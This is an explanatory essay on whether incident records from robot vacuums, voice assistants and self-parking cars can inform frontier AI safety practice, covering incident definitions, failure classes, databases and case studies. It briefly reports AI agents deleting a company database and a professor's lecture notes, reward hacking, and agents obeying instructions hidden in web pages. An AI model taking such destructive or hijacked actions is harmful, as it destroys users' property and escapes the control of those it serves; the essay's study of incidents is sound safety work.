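# Whether low-stakes incidents with consumer robots should inform frontier AI safety practice

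## The question and the terms it needs

Consumer robots and other household AI products, such as robot vacuums, self-parking cars and voice assistants, fail often, mostly with minor consequences. Recall notices, complaints, customer reviews and public incident databases record these failures. The developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems built on them, are trying to prevent failures on a much larger scale. Whether the household records could help them is an open question.

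Incidents with consumer robots can be very different from incidents with more capable AI systems. A robot vacuum might run over a dog's mess at night and spread it across the carpet, leaving the owner to pay a cleaner. In April 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In both cases, a machine ruined something its owner valued before anyone stepped in, but the two machines have little else in common. The vacuum follows a cleaning routine with a handful of sensors, while Cursor is a capable agent, an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Someone trying to prevent another wiped database, or something far worse, could reasonably ask what they would learn from records of robot vacuum accidents.

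### Incidents, hazards, near misses and recalls

Different fields define "incident" differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out definitions written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm must have already happened, and may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, people's legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

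The definition sets no minimum level of harm. A soiled carpet is harm to property, so the robot vacuum case counts as an incident. The wiped database also counts, because harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses. "Use" includes deliberate misuse and uses the maker never intended.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms but has not done so. It may be a lasting condition in a system's design, training or surroundings. For example, a robot vacuum whose camera cannot tell dog mess from a dark floor tile is a hazard even before it touches any mess. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if circumstances had been slightly different, such as the vacuum's battery running out just before it reaches the mess. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards.

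They also grade incidents by severity. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health or property, a serious violation of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one. The grades rank events by outcome, not cause, so the claim that minor incidents and disasters have a common cause needs separate evidence.

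Aviation defines "incident" differently. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. An aviation incident is therefore often what the OECD would call a hazard, and comparing AI incident counts with aviation incident counts can easily mean comparing harms with near misses. The public AI Incident Database, which *When AI Systems Fail* introduced, includes both. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, put its contents at more than 1,200 incidents "of harm or near misses".

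A recall is a remedy, and it can happen without anyone having been harmed. The US road safety regulator says in *How recalls work* that a recall follows when the regulator or the manufacturer decides that a vehicle or its equipment poses an unreasonable safety risk or fails to meet minimum standards. The manufacturer must then tell owners and fix the problem for free. The fix is now often a software update. Smith (2024) argues in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that a software update is a recall if it fixes a safety problem but not if it improves an already safe car, though some people have argued that even updates that fix safety problems are not really recalls. Smith calls a recall done through software a "virtual recall" and expects it to reach nearly 100 percent of the affected vehicles. Smith adds that an easy fix does not make the underlying defect less serious.

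### Three ways to fail

AI safety researchers commonly sort failures into specification, robustness and assurance. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed these classes in the first post of DeepMind's safety blog, which *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announced. Arnold and Toner (2021) used them in *AI Accidents*, a guide for policymakers published as a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with invented scenarios of driverless taxis and power grids. A learning heating controller in an ordinary house can illustrate the classes equally well.

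In a specification failure, the system does what its makers built or told it to do, but the result is not what anyone wanted. Suppose the makers train a heating controller to keep the hall thermostat reading 19 degrees and the gas bill low. It learns to heat the hall and shut off the heating in the bedrooms, which meets both targets but leaves the children's bedrooms cold. This is also a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

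A robustness failure happens when a system fails at its intended task because conditions differ from those it was built or trained for. For example, suppose the family moves the thermostat next to a new oven. On baking days the oven warms the thermostat, so the controller turns the boiler off even when the rest of the house is cold. The controller has the right objective, but the thermostat's readings no longer track the temperature of the house as they did in training.

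Assurance is about whether people can monitor and control the system while it runs. For example, the boiler breaks down while the family is on holiday in January, but the controller's app keeps displaying the target temperature instead of the measured one, so anyone who checks it thinks the house is warm. An assurance failure often accompanies another kind of failure and determines how long it lasts. Arnold and Toner also point out that people stop monitoring a system after seeing it work well for months.

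The classes overlap, and a short newspaper report of a misbehaving device will often fit two of them. They are still useful because each calls for a different repair: a better objective, wider training and testing, or a more accurate display. Observed failures are especially important in this field because machine learning lacks the guarantees that other engineers rely on. Control theory lets aircraft builders validate some parts to an extremely low chance of failure, but CSET notes in an overview of the three classes that no similar method yet exists for modern machine learning.

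### What makes the stakes low

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use "low stakes" more precisely than everyday speech, where it means that not much money is involved. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) adopt Paul Christiano's definition, under which a setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. If ρ is the most damage a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before the developers can retrain the system, then the setting is low-stakes when ρk, the most damage possible before a correction, is small relative to the total value at stake.

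The definition is useful because, given a perfect training objective, developers could keep the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The average loss per decision would then be about ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The system makes its mistakes early, the developers retrain it, and the average loss falls as acceptable decisions accumulate, but this doesn't help if one of the early mistakes is ruinous.

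Suppose one night's cleaning counts as one decision, the worst it can do is ruin a £300 carpet, and the maker needs fourteen nights to send out a fix. For a single home, ρk is £4,200. For a maker with a million vacuums running the same software, it is £4.2 billion, because every unit can repeat the mistake every night until the fix arrives. Actual losses would be a tiny fraction of that ceiling, since few homes have dog mess on the floor on any given night. Still, a failure that does little damage in one home can be expensive across a product line. Arnold and Toner list the use of one model in many places at once among the risk factors for severe accidents.

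The formula combines three conditions that are easier to check separately. First, the harm the device can do has a low upper limit. Second, someone notices the damage before it spreads or repeats. Third, someone can repair it. (A permanent loss appears in the formula as a large ρ.) A low-stakes failure meets all three conditions. A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is very large or cannot be undone.

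Household devices do not always pass. If the heating fails in January and the app doesn't show it, the damage is limited to the value of the house, and a plumber and a plasterer can repair it, but nobody notices until the pipes have burst. If a voice assistant mishears a command and sends a recording of a family quarrel to a colleague, the owner notices within a minute and the harm stops with one listener, but the colleague cannot unhear it. The harm from the wiped database depends on something outside the agent, which is whether a recent backup is stored elsewhere. Restoring one might take an afternoon, but the company may not survive without it.

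Whether a machine is low-stakes depends on its setting, not its type. A simple machine would not be low-stakes if it could cause serious harm by opening a valve, whereas Buhl and colleagues apply the term to a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. In their hypothetical set-up, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period of perhaps twelve hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They argue that this is plausibly low-stakes, provided the security holds.

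### What frontier developers do about safety

Frontier AI safety practice consists of evaluations before and after release, safeguards, monitoring, incident response, and published documents that commit a company to all of these. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the documents of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards on deployed models and some form of accountability, and eleven describe security for model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger protections. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework of this kind.

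Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Behaviour evaluations measure what a model does when left to its work, including whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers both capability and behaviour over a model's life. It describes isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public does, followed by incident response and disclosure.

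Household records don't fit easily into this framework. The most common threat models behind the thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and they involve a model that is good at something dangerous, whereas an incident with a vacuum and a soiled carpet involves a machine that is bad at a harmless task. The connection is easier to see with misalignment or loss of control, which Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI include among their threats, and with behaviour evaluations generally. Hoffmann objects to the emphasis on capability for a different reason. In the incidents on record, the risk of harm correlates only weakly with how capable the model was, and many of the harms came from single-purpose systems. This describes past incidents fairly, but it can't establish what models with abilities that no earlier system had will do.

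The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence that frontier AI safety practice is effective in the real world, and attributes this partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

### Four meanings of "inform"

A person who says that household failures should inform frontier practice may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest use of incident records is to suggest hypotheses: someone reads about a failure and wonders whether a capable agent could fail the same way. This takes only one well-described case and a mechanism that could plausibly operate in the new system, and a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to check it. Hoffmann uses incident records this way. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm, including misuse, malfunction and failed human oversight, from more than 200 cases, and offers the mechanisms as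 a starting point for the risk modelling expected of developers under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Records might also supply test cases. Partnership on AI gives the example of a woman in China whom an automated system shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and argues that engineers of self-driving cars must include such images in their safety tests. A record used this way must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the situation. Its value also depends on carry-over, the degree to which a finding about one kind of system holds for another. Carry-over is easy to believe between a street camera and a car's camera, but a claim that it exists between a vacuum and a coding agent needs an argument, and preferably an experiment.

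Estimating rates and making forecasts require much better data. To turn a count of incidents into a rate, researchers need to know how often people used the system, and reporting must be reasonably complete. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism and overrepresents incidents that attract attention. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compares 695 incidents at low and high levels of autonomy. It treats its counts as a description of what became public and draws no inference from differences in their size. Forecasting catastrophes from small failures would require both good rates and evidence that the frequencies of small failures and catastrophes rise and fall together.

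The remaining claim, about institutions, is that the way other industries report and fix failures could serve as a model for frontier AI. Arnold and Toner recommend a shared repository of AI accidents and near misses that keeps commercially sensitive details confidential, with the US aviation incident database as one precedent. Partnership on AI attributes an eightyfold fall in aviation fatalities since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by incidents, though aircraft and air traffic control also changed a great deal over those years. Supporting the claim requires evidence that such an arrangement reduced harm in its own field, and that the conditions it relied on, such as a manufacturer that can reach every unit and a regulator that can require fixes, also exist for frontier models. The claim could hold even if robot vacuums and coding agents never failed in the same way.

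## What incident databases and recall files record

The contents of a failure record depend largely on who filed it and why. If a robot vacuum spreads dog mess across a carpet, the owner may write an angry review, but the incident will rarely make the news, and a safety regulator looking for injury risks has no reason to open a file on it.

### Databases built from news reports

Anyone can submit a link to a public report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors accept the event if someone can plausibly argue that an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. They keep a separate list of "issues", which are roughly what the OECD calls hazards.

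Each incident in the AI Incident Database has a number and a date, and each report attached to it has a title, source, author, submitter and publication date (McGregor, 2021, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). Entries now also name the alleged developer, the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) and the people harmed. None of these fields records the software version, the technical cause or the number of people who use the product. Outside groups can add their own classifications, but these cover only some incidents. When the database held just over 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that its taxonomy of technical causes covered 188 of them.

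McGregor designed the database for people who build and sell products. In one of McGregor's examples, a social network is about to launch automatic translation. Its risk officer searches for "translate" and finds a case in which software turned "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested the user who posted it. The news story suggests a problem worth checking, even though it doesn't explain the mistranslation.

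The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports when Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded it in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights*. By mid-November 2026, entry numbers on its home page had reached 1828. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, up from the 108 Atherton listed for the three months to the end of January. The database's funding is also changing. In January 2026, the nonprofit behind it announced a one-year trial partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations, which get early access to the data and a direct say in how the database develops.

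The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, so nobody has to submit a report. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then writes a summary, labels the event an incident or a hazard, and explains the label. Other fields cover the industry, the type of harm, the people affected, the system's task and sometimes its level of autonomy. In November 2026, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

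Much of that difference comes from what the monitor includes. Its hazards for one week in November included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components and a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years. The same week's list included a low-stakes failure in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor later recovered them. A researcher looking for cases like this one has to sort through a lot of policy news and scams.

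The third large collection, the AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes public submissions and relies mainly on the general and trade press. Its scope is broader because it accepts incidents that involve no AI. Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched all three collections for deaths and near-deaths and found more than 50 incidents with robots. A substantial portion of the robots were not controlled by AI, since industrial robots usually follow conventional programs and surgeons operate surgical robots remotely. A search for "robot" in these collections will therefore return many incidents that provide no evidence about how AI fails.

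### Government files on cars and household products

Government safety files usually begin with a report required by law or a complaint. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers cars, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most household products. In the European Union, national authorities alert one another to dangerous products through the Safety Gate system.

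| Record | Who files it | What triggers it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA complaint | Vehicle owner | A safety problem the owner chooses to report | Model, component, any crash or injury, the owner's account |
| NHTSA recall report | Manufacturer | A safety defect or a failure to meet a standard | Number of vehicles, estimated share with the defect, description, chronology, remedy |
| NHTSA crash report | Manufacturers and operators named in a standing order first issued in 2021 | Certain crashes with automated driving or driver assistance in use shortly before impact | Vehicle, location, conditions, injuries, a narrative that companies can partly withhold |
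| CPSC public report | Consumers, health workers, officials | An injury from a product, or a risk of one | Product, what happened, any comment from the maker |
| CPSC recall notice | Company, together with the agency | A hazard serious enough to need a remedy | Units sold, hazard, known incidents and injuries, remedy |
| Safety Gate alert | National authority | Action against a dangerous product | Product, type of risk, the defect, measures taken |

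Most low-stakes failures never reach these files. The CPSC and Safety Gate deal with dangerous products, so their files cover a vacuum that overheats but not one that misses half the bedroom. The crash-reporting order also has thresholds, so if a car with driver assistance scrapes a garage wall and nobody is hurt, the manufacturer will not normally have to report it. The owner can still complain to NHTSA, and these complaints are probably the best official source on minor failures of self-parking cars.

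A recall report describes what the vehicle does wrong and how the manufacturer will fix it. For a software defect, the report can leave out how the fault got into the code and why the manufacturer's tests missed it, which is what another developer would most want to know. NHTSA can learn more from its own investigations, such as the one into Tesla's Smart Summon parking feature, because it can demand data from the manufacturer.

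### What customer reviews add

Customer reviews cover the everyday failures that journalists and regulators ignore. In *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures* (2022), Honig, Bartal and colleagues read 10,072 Amazon reviews of robots: 8,306 of vacuum cleaners, 1,357 of pool cleaners, 329 of grill cleaners and 80 of lawnmowers. Two annotators independently labelled each failure, and a third person settled their disagreements. The researchers found 119 recurring failures and grouped them into twelve types.

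Some 45 percent of the reviews described at least one failure. The most common types were problems with completing the task (the robot gets stuck, spreads dirt or doesn't return to its dock), "robustness and resilience", and the effort the robot demands of its owner. The other nine were:

- incompatibility with the home, such as scaring the pets
- design choices the customer disliked
- the way the robot goes about its task
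- value for money
- safety
- charging and battery
- user confusion
- customer service
- connection and updates

"Robustness and resilience" mostly covers robots that stopped working and parts that broke, so it doesn't mean robustness failure in the AI safety sense. A wheel that falls off after six months is a hardware fault, and we learn nothing from it about how software copes with unfamiliar conditions.

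The twelve types also fall into three broader categories. Of the reviews that described a failure, 74 percent described a technical one, 49 percent a problem in the interaction between the robot and people or its surroundings, and 37 percent a problem with the company's service or decisions. A review could count in more than one category.

Technical failures lowered star ratings the most, and among the twelve failure types, robustness and resilience had the largest effect. Safety problems were among the types that affected ratings least, partly because they were rare. Apart from a few grill cleaners that caught fire, most involved actual or possible damage to property. A statistical model predicted a review's star rating correctly from its failure types about 70 percent of the time, only slightly better than always guessing five stars, the rating that 65 percent of the reviews gave.

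About a quarter of the five-star reviews described a failure, so a company that reads only its bad reviews will miss many problems that customers tolerated. Honig and colleagues trained a language model to detect whether a review described a failure, and it was 89 percent accurate on vacuum reviews.

Reviews can also record a chain of events that no single fault report would contain. One model of robot vacuum had sensors to stop it falling down stairs, but they registered dark carpets as a drop, so the robot did not clean them. Some owners covered the sensors with tape. The robots then cleaned the carpets, but some fell down the stairs. An engineer who saw only the last step might blame the owners, and the carpet fault might seem harmless on its own.

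Customers usually can't say what caused a failure. Honig and colleagues first tried to separate design failures, system failures, mistaken expectations and user errors, but the customer reviews often lacked the information to do so. A customer knows that the robot skipped the bedroom but not whether the map, the sensor or the cleaning schedule was at fault. Sorting the same reviews into specification and robustness failures would be difficult for the same reason.

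The reviewers are not typical customers, because people with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews. Honig and colleagues also cite estimates that 16 to 33 percent of online reviews are fake. And customers can't report problems they don't notice. The annotators found worries about privacy in the vacuum reviews, but none about security.

### Robot vacuums in the AI Incident Database

News coverage of robot vacuums has nearly the opposite emphasis. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 521* concerns images that development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 captured in people's homes in 2020. iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, whose workers labelled them for use as training data. Some of the images, including intimate household scenes, later appeared in private Facebook and Discord groups. The entry is based on a single 2022 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

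The AI Incident Database's *Incident 842* records that hackers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities in May 2024. They watched through the cameras, shouted racial slurs through the speakers and used a vacuum to chase a dog in Los Angeles. Security researchers had described a flaw in the product at a hacking conference the previous December. Ecovacs denied that anyone had breached its systems and blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services.

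Software labeled both entries as privacy and security incidents caused mainly by a human. Such software still misclassifies some incidents, but these labels look right. The iRobot images leaked after they had left the robot, and the Deebots followed the hackers' commands. The robots did not pursue the wrong objective or misjudge a room in either case. The cases are useful to companies that collect images from customers' homes or let people control devices remotely, but they have little bearing on how an AI system comes to do the wrong thing by itself.

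None of the 122 entries numbered 1471 to 1592, which editors added in mid-2026, has a title about a robot vacuum. Of the full batch of 148, Atherton puts 27 under scams and fraud, 25 under political influence and 18 under physical machines and robotics. At least nine of those 18 concern robotaxis, and two concern delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters. Customer reviews contain more material on household robots with badly chosen goals.

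### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Aviation, the usual model for AI incident reporting, has two different kinds of record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and its files list the weather, the aircraft, the operator and the phase of flight alongside a full narrative. NASA separately collects confidential accounts of problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. It warns against using these voluntary reports to estimate how common a problem is, because the people who choose to write are not a random sample. A count of the reports gives only a minimum, since many similar events go unreported.

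Aviation can calculate incident rates because airlines record how much they fly. Advocates of AI incident databases often cite an eightyfold fall in aviation fatalities, which McGregor notes is measured per passenger mile. The AI databases have no comparable measure of how often people used the system.

Comparing models by their number of incident reports can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in one year Model A cleans 500,000 homes 200 times each, and its owners report 300 incidents of damage. Model B cleans 20,000 homes 150 times each, and its owners report 30. Model A has ten times as many reports, but it completed 100 million cleaning runs, against 3 million for Model B. That is 3 reports per million runs for Model A and 10 per million for Model B, so Model A appears to be safer.

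Even this comparison assumes that both groups of owners are equally likely to report damage. Suppose Model A's owners report one incident in 20, because the complaint form is hard to find, while Model B's owners report one in two. The true figures are then 6,000 incidents for Model A and 60 for Model B, or 60 and 20 per million runs, and Model B is safer after all. A researcher needs both the exposure and the reporting rate to tell which vacuum is safer, and public databases supply neither.

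Tuovinen runs into this problem with real cars. Well over 30 of the incidents in that search were fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, and the vast majority involved Teslas. But some makes are much more popular than others, and in many of the crashes it is unclear whether Tesla's Autopilot was on.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. After seeing reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton went back through the local press and added a series of earlier incidents from the country. These additions make the record of Kosovo more complete but harder to compare with records of other places. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The database relies almost entirely on articles in English.

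The number of articles about an incident is a poor measure of its importance. McGregor originally expected it to indicate public interest, but Richards and colleagues found that it often depends on how long one volunteer kept searching. One prolific contributor told them about stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. The entry on the Ecovacs hacking has 16 articles, many of which retell a single investigation by ABC News in Australia, while the entry on the leaked Roomba images has one.

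One entry can also stand for many events. The Ecovacs entry, for example, covers hacked robots in at least three homes. Paeth and colleagues describe this as a general problem with widely used products, since the same system can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way. The editors file repeats as "variants" of the first known case if they share its causes, harms and AI system. This keeps the database readable, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

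The OECD's monitor shows incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news. That share has declined, even though incidents and hazards have been getting more media attention. This could mean that AI has become safer, or only that newspapers now publish more about other AI topics, such as companies' profits.

### The missing technical detail

Even a complete count of incidents would not help a developer prevent the next failure without some account of the cause. Richards and colleagues agree with several earlier papers that news reports leave out the details developers would need to avoid repeating a mistake. They think the AI Incident Database has fallen short of its original, aviation-inspired purpose and is more valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react to harm.

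The editors had hoped that companies would fill the gap. Since 2023, the editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues examined all 163 tagged reports, which belonged to 48 incidents, and judged that only five were official statements that a responsible company had volunteered. Most of the others were quotes that journalists or regulators had obtained, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

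The five included a blog post by Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a field report about a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from what had happened but did not say what they had learned or would do differently. Companies seemed no more likely to respond when the public knew whom to blame. Cases in which one known organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of the incidents with responses. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 48 incidents had responses.

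Some accidents have much better records. Richards and colleagues cite Carl Macrae's study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones as well as technical ones. He could do this because public investigators had examined the crash and published their findings. Few household robot failures will be investigated this thoroughly, since a full investigation would cost far more than the damage.

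Paeth and colleagues, who help to run the database, answered the general criticism before Richards and colleagues published their study. They agree that news reports often lack the facts, but argue that no reporting system can avoid the problem entirely. A device's logs may be lost or corrupted, customers may have modified the system, and investigators may be unable to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Aviation and cybersecurity investigators face similar uncertainty and report incidents anyway. The editors deal with it by marking each suggested cause as known or possible, so that later readers can revise it.

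This is a good reason to keep collecting incidents, but it doesn't answer the complaint about usefulness. A developer who reads that a sensor fault was "possible" still has to find out whether it happened. Companies hold most of the missing facts. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that incident data sharing by companies and governments has not materialised in the eight years since work on the database began. Companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in their models, but a candid written account of harm could help someone sue them.

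McGregor advises companies to gather this information internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make a company's next vacuum safer, but its competitors and the developers of frontier AI would learn nothing from it.

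## Specification failures in household devices

Household records would be most relevant to frontier AI if they contained real specification failures, because alignment researchers worry about the same failures in capable agents. But a soiled carpet looks the same whether the vacuum had a bad objective or failed to detect the mess, so telling the two apart requires a stricter definition of specification failure.

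### A definition and a worked example

Suppose a device can take any of several actions. Let V(a) be how good the result of action a is by the designer's own ranking, and let U(a) be the score the device's objective function gives that action. The device takes the action a* with the highest U. A specification failure happens when V(a*) is low enough to count as harm and another available action would have had an acceptable result. Without the harm threshold, every device would be failing all the time, since no objective matches its designer's wishes exactly.

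A hypothetical robot vacuum cleans a flat with 40 square metres of floor. Its designer wants clean floors, but cleanliness is hard to measure, so the vacuum scores each plan by the area it covers. One night the dog leaves a mess in the hallway. The designer would give a plan one point for each square metre it cleans and subtract ten for each square metre it soils.

| Plan | Area covered (U) | Area cleaned | Area soiled | Value to the designer (V) |
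|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every room, driving through the mess | 40 | 28 | 12 | 28 − 120 = −92 |
| Go around the mess | 38 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Stop at the mess | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The vacuum drives through the mess because that plan scores two points more than going around it. The result is 130 points worse by the designer's ranking. On a night without a mess, the vacuum soils nothing, so U and V are equal for every plan. A company that tested the vacuum only in clean flats would think the objective was perfect.

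We can tell a specification failure from a robustness failure by asking whether better perception alone would have prevented the harm. The vacuum in the example has a specification failure, because even with a flawless camera it would still get 40 points for driving through the mess, and so would still do it. If the makers had instead used V as the objective, but the camera could not tell the mess from a dark floor tile, the vacuum's software would predict 40 points for covering every room, but the actual result would be −92. This would be a robustness failure, because a flawless camera would have prevented it.

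"Perception" here has to include predicting what will happen next. A vacuum that detects dog mess but lacks the information that its wheels will spread it needs that information rather than a different objective. The test also works only if someone knows which objective the device acted on, and that objective may differ from the advertised purpose.

### Two vacuum cleaners

The best-known dog mess case dates from August 2016, when an owner named Jesse Newton posted about it online. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a vacuum that ran over the mess and continued its cleaning cycle. The paper places the incident in Florida, but the Guardian article it cites places it in Arkansas. The failure was apparently common, since the article's headline quotes the Roomba's creator as saying "we see this a lot".

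Whether better perception would have helped depends on how the vacuum used its sensors. Jones (2020), a co-inventor of the original Roomba, explains in *Don't Fear the Robot* that it drove forward until its front bumper hit something and then turned. Dog mess is too soft to press a bumper. If Newton's vacuum worked the same way, adding a perfect camera without changing the rules would have made no difference, so this was a specification failure. But if its software already steered around every obstacle it detected, the vacuum only needed to detect one more kind, so this was a robustness failure. The later Roomba j7+ can detect pet mess, according to DesignTAXI. That fix fits either explanation, because a new detector may or may not come with a new rule about what to avoid.

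In the second case, in early 2015, a robot vacuum sucked in the hair of a 52-year-old woman sleeping on the floor of her home in Changwon, South Korea. She lost some hair but was otherwise unharmed. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) reported that four firefighters freed her, and included a fire station photograph dated 3 February. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), a reprint from the Daily Telegraph, mentioned two paramedics and gave the date as 3 January, but the photograph makes February more likely.

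iRobot said at the time that this vacuum was not a Roomba, though people often call it one. McGrath (2015) quoted the company's statement in *Disaster strikes when woman falls asleep on the floor near her robot*. Crowe (2015) blamed a Roomba in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* and later added iRobot's correction at the top, but the body of the article still names the Roomba. Five years later, Saisubramanian and colleagues also called it a Roomba. An engineer who relied on their paper could study the wrong company's design.

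Several reports said the vacuum mistook the woman's hair for dust, but it may not have been detecting dust at all. A simple vacuum runs its brush over everything, and if this one worked that way, better sensors would not have helped. If it did look for dirt, the failure was one of robustness, and a better sensor could have distinguished hair on a head from hair on the floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. They write that the problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, where sleeping on the floor is more common, so the homes differed from those the designers had in mind.

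The incident also involved an assurance failure, whatever the vacuum's objective was. The woman told a South Korean television network that she looked for the power switch but the machine kept running.

### Two Alexa cases

In January 2017, news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had asked her family's Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, to play dollhouse with her and get her a dollhouse. A $160 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies arrived. When a San Diego television station covered the story, its presenter said the words "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air, and viewers then complained about their own devices. The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) reported that the devices had tried to place orders, while Fortune (2017) described "erroneous purchases".

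The broadcast probably didn't lead to any purchases. Snopes, a fact-checking site, investigated that February and could not confirm any orders. Amazon said that buying by voice requires a spoken "yes" after the request, and Snopes could not get around this step on two devices. On this evidence, the broadcast was at most a near miss. Even the girl's order is puzzling, since the device log her mother showed reporters shows that Alexa replied that it couldn't find an answer.

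Better perception alone might not have prevented the Echo from responding to the broadcast. Gizmodo noted that Alexa could not recognise who was speaking, and Amazon later gave its advertisements acoustic fingerprints so that an Echo would recognise them and not respond. But even an Echo that could tell the presenter's voice came from a television would have responded if its rule was to respond to anyone who says "Alexa". Deciding whose orders count is a matter of specification, as it is when an AI agent reads instructions hidden in a web page. The test therefore gives no clear answer for the broadcast.

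The girl's order is closer to a specification failure. If it went through as her family described, a device that correctly identified her voice would still have bought the dollhouse, because no rule stopped a six-year-old from spending $160. Her family later added such a rule by requiring a four-digit code for orders.

In the other Alexa case, from December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked for a challenge, and Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* gives the full reply, which the girl's mother had posted on Twitter. Alexa said the challenge came from the web and named the website. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021), the source was reportedly an article warning about such challenges.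 Amazon confirmed the error to the BBC. The reports describe no injury, so the case counts as a hazard rather than an incident.

This is the most convincing specification failure of the five cases. Alexa interpreted the girl's words correctly and found a passage that matched them, so a better microphone would not have helped. If the software ranked passages by how well they matched the question, a dangerous challenge was a very good match for a request for a challenge.

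The incident could arguably be called a robustness failure instead. Boing Boing's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to electrocute herself* (2021) quotes Amazon as saying it designed Alexa to give "accurate, relevant, and helpful information". A system with that objective would have rejected the passage if it had interpreted the article correctly. But a press statement is weak evidence of what the software was scoring. Amazon also said it had updated Alexa to prevent such suggestions, but that doesn't show whether it changed the objective or just blocked the passage.

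### The Volvo demonstration

A video that spread in May 2015 showed a Volvo XC60 reversing slowly, pausing, and then accelerating into a group of onlookers. It hit two men, who were bruised but not seriously hurt. The website that posted the video suggested that the car had malfunctioned while parking itself. Volvo told Davidson (2015, *This car safety demo went terribly wrong*) that a dealer was demonstrating City Safety, a feature that helps prevent low-speed collisions with other vehicles. City Safety could not detect pedestrians, and this car lacked the optional $3,000 system that could.

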